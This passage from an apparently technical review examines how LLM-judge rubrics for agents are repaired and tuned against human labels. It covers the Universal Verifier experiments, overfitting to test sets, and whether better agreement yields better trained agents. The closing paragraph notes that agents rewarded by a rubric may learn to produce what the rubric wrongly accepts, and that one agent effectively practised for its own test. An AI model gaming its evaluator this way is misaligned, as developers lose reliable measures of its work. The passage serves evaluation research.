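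Ryan and colleagues tested the result on separate data from five tasks. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, tau on product descriptions was 0.382, compared with 0.272 for a judge that followed the original instructions for human raters. They report a largest gain of 33.4%, but these two figures imply 40%. On code suggestions, tau was 0.145, barely above the 0.138 of the best existing measure. On travel plans, where the system learned from only 37 rated examples, GPT-4o-mini's tau was −0.034, worse than the 0.199 it achieved with the original instructions.

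Ryan and colleagues varied the number of human ratings on three datasets and found that accuracy stopped improving at about 80. With fewer ratings, the result depended heavily on which examples people had rated. A specially trained scoring model typically needs thousands of ratings, so 80 is far fewer, but the developer must collect them again for each new kind of task. The developer may also have to rerun the system for a new judge, because the team found that measures built with one model worked less well when another model applied them.

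Testing also requires ratings beyond those 80. With 80 test items, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval of about 0.32 to 0.65. Scoring the same items with the old and new rubrics estimates the difference more precisely, but a small improvement could still be hard to confirm.

*PReMISE* (2026) repairs rubrics using people's choices between two pieces of work. A person has to read both pieces to make each choice, so 80 choices could mean reading up to 160 pieces.

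Han and Kim suggest reducing the number of labels needed by using the judges' disagreements to find unclear criteria, then asking people only what those criteria should mean. For the hotel criterion, it might be enough to ask whether a correct report that the hotel is full counts. They haven't tested this, but it would replace the model's guess with a person's answer.

### Thirty-two experiments on the same attempts

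The Universal Verifier is the best-documented example of repeated repair. Over three weeks, one of its developers ran 32 experiments, changing the prompts and code and checking each version against human labels on the same 140 attempts. Kappa for the outcome rose from near zero to about 0.7. Rosset and colleagues credit the largest gains to general rules that came from reading many attempts. For instance, after seeing the verifier fail agents over trivial details, the developer added a rule to separate nitpicks from critical failures.

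Rosset and colleagues also gave the job to an automated researcher, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. It had the verifier's code and the team's design principles, but the roughly 2,000 lines of prompts were left blank. In about a day it reached a kappa of about 0.55. They call this 70% of the expert's quality, although 0.55 is closer to 80% of the expert's 0.7. It mostly made small changes, such as adjusting thresholds or tightening wording that had caused a particular failure.

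When the automated researcher started from the expert's best version instead, it slightly exceeded the expert's highest kappa. It could keep a change only if kappa rose and the verifier didn't pass more failed attempts. The system rejected two of its changes because the process false positive rate had reached 5.88%. The published rates imply that only 34 of the 140 attempts failed on process, so at that rate the verifier had wrongly passed just two.

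Random variation affected these decisions too. In its sixth run, the researcher showed the verifier its own rubric score before asking for the outcome, and kappa rose. It then rejected another change because kappa was lower than in that run. A later run with no changes gave a kappa of 0.64, which showed that the sixth run's kappa had been high by chance. The researcher then tried the rejected change again and kept it.

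### Tuning to the test set

Because kappa varied by up to 0.07 between runs with identical prompts, choosing the version with the highest score partly selects for luck. If a developer tried 32 equally good versions with a true kappa of 0.64, and repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would score about 0.70 on average. The Universal Verifier's versions differed in quality, since the early ones barely agreed with people, but the last few hundredths of the gain could easily come from selecting a lucky run.

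Running each version several times reduces the effect of chance, but not the risk that the rules fit only these 140 attempts. A rule about nitpicks might give the right result on ten of them and the wrong result on ten new ones. The team had a second agent check that the automated researcher wasn't copying test examples into the prompts, but this prevents only the most obvious form of overfitting.

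Kappa averaged 0.64 on the attempts used for tuning but was only 0.39 on the Browserbase raters' independent labels. Tuning may explain some of the drop, but the tasks and raters were also different. Setting aside some in-house attempts at the start, and not using them until the rubric is finished, would separate these causes.

Han and Kim similarly used 20% of each dataset to find disputed criteria and the rest to test the new wording. They extracted the human labels for the test only after fixing every rubric, and they kept all summaries of the same article on one side of the split. For agents, all attempts at one task belong on the same side, because a criterion repaired for one attempt will probably help with the others.

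Each set of test labels is good for only one such check. If the developer changes the rubric because of a disappointing result, those labels have influenced the repair, and the next version must be tested on new ones.

### Does better agreement train better agents?

Agreement with people may be only a means to an end for a developer who uses the scores in training. Ding's generated rubrics trained a better web agent than Prometheus did, and the full results cover more ways of choosing the training pairs. The next table compares each method's correlation with experts on WebArena and the share of WebArena tasks the trained agent completed:

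| How the pairs were chosen | r with experts | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 17.4% |
| G-Eval | 0.54 | 20.1% |
| Prometheus | 0.61 | 21.0% |
| Generated rubric, weighted mean | 0.74 | 24.3% |
| Generated rubric, geometric mean | 0.76 | 25.1% |
| Generated rubric, with filter | 0.79 | 27.8% |

The five scoring methods rank in the same order in both columns, and also on ToolBench and AgentBench. But three of the five are versions of Ding's system, so this is close to a comparison of three judges. The filter also changes which attempts go into training, so its effect on the agent may not come from better agreement. The model completed 12.3% of tasks before this training, so training on random pairs produced about a third of the best method's gain.

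Another of Ding's experiments, which used the scores directly as rewards while the agent practised, fits the pattern less well. After 3,000 practice attempts, the agent completed 21.2% of tasks when Prometheus was the judge and 18.7% when GPT-4 gave a single overall score. If this GPT-4 judge is the one used without a rubric in the earlier comparison, it had agreed slightly better with the experts than Prometheus had (0.64 against 0.61), but its scores produced a worse agent.

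The two equally accurate judges that Wang and colleagues used to train a phone agent were part of a larger experiment with four sources of reward. One was AndroidWorld's own program for checking the result, and the others were their simple judging prompt run on three models. Each success rate is the best point in training, averaged over three runs:

| Source of reward | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Success, easy tasks | Success, all tasks |
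|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 94.6% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 93.6% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 75.6% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 93.6% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

Agents trained on more accurate rewards again performed better, but the comparison unfairly favoured the checking program. The program was also used to determine whether the trained agents had succeeded, so the agent trained on its verdicts had practised for that test. This may explain why the program's 2.4-point lead over GPT-5-mini in accuracy became a 9.2-point lead in success on the easy tasks.

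Without the checking program, the comparison covers three models applying the same prompt, and two of them are equally accurate. Precision doesn't predict how well the trained agents rank, since GPT-5-mini trained a better agent than GPT-5.2 did. F1 doesn't predict it either, although it is one of the best guides to whether a judge ranks agents correctly. Qwen's F1 is about 0.86 and GPT-5.2's is about 0.84, but GPT-5.2 trained the slightly better agent, at least at the best point in training.

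Ryan and colleagues tested their measures by using them to guide an automatic method for improving an airline assistant's prompt. They built the measures from 200 attempts at 25 tasks, using the benchmark's pass-or-fail results in place of human ratings. On 25 other tasks, the assistant's success rate rose from 60% to 72% (±6 points) with the measures and to 68% (±11 points) with the pass-or-fail results. Given these margins of error, the measures worked about as well as the pass-or-fail results.

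In all three studies, better scores generally led to better agents. However, each study compares only a handful of judges, and none tests an agent before and after the repair of a single fault. Ding's test of components comes closest. Replacing a fixed template for web tasks with generated criteria improved the correlation with experts by 0.07 and raised the trained agent's success rate from 22.4% to 24.0%.

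Training also changes the work the judge marks. An agent rewarded for passing a rubric may learn to produce whatever the rubric wrongly accepts, such as a confident report that a hotel is full. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which imperfect rewards predictably lowered performance. A rubric that agreed with people before training should therefore be compared with human judgments again afterwards, using the new agent's attempts.
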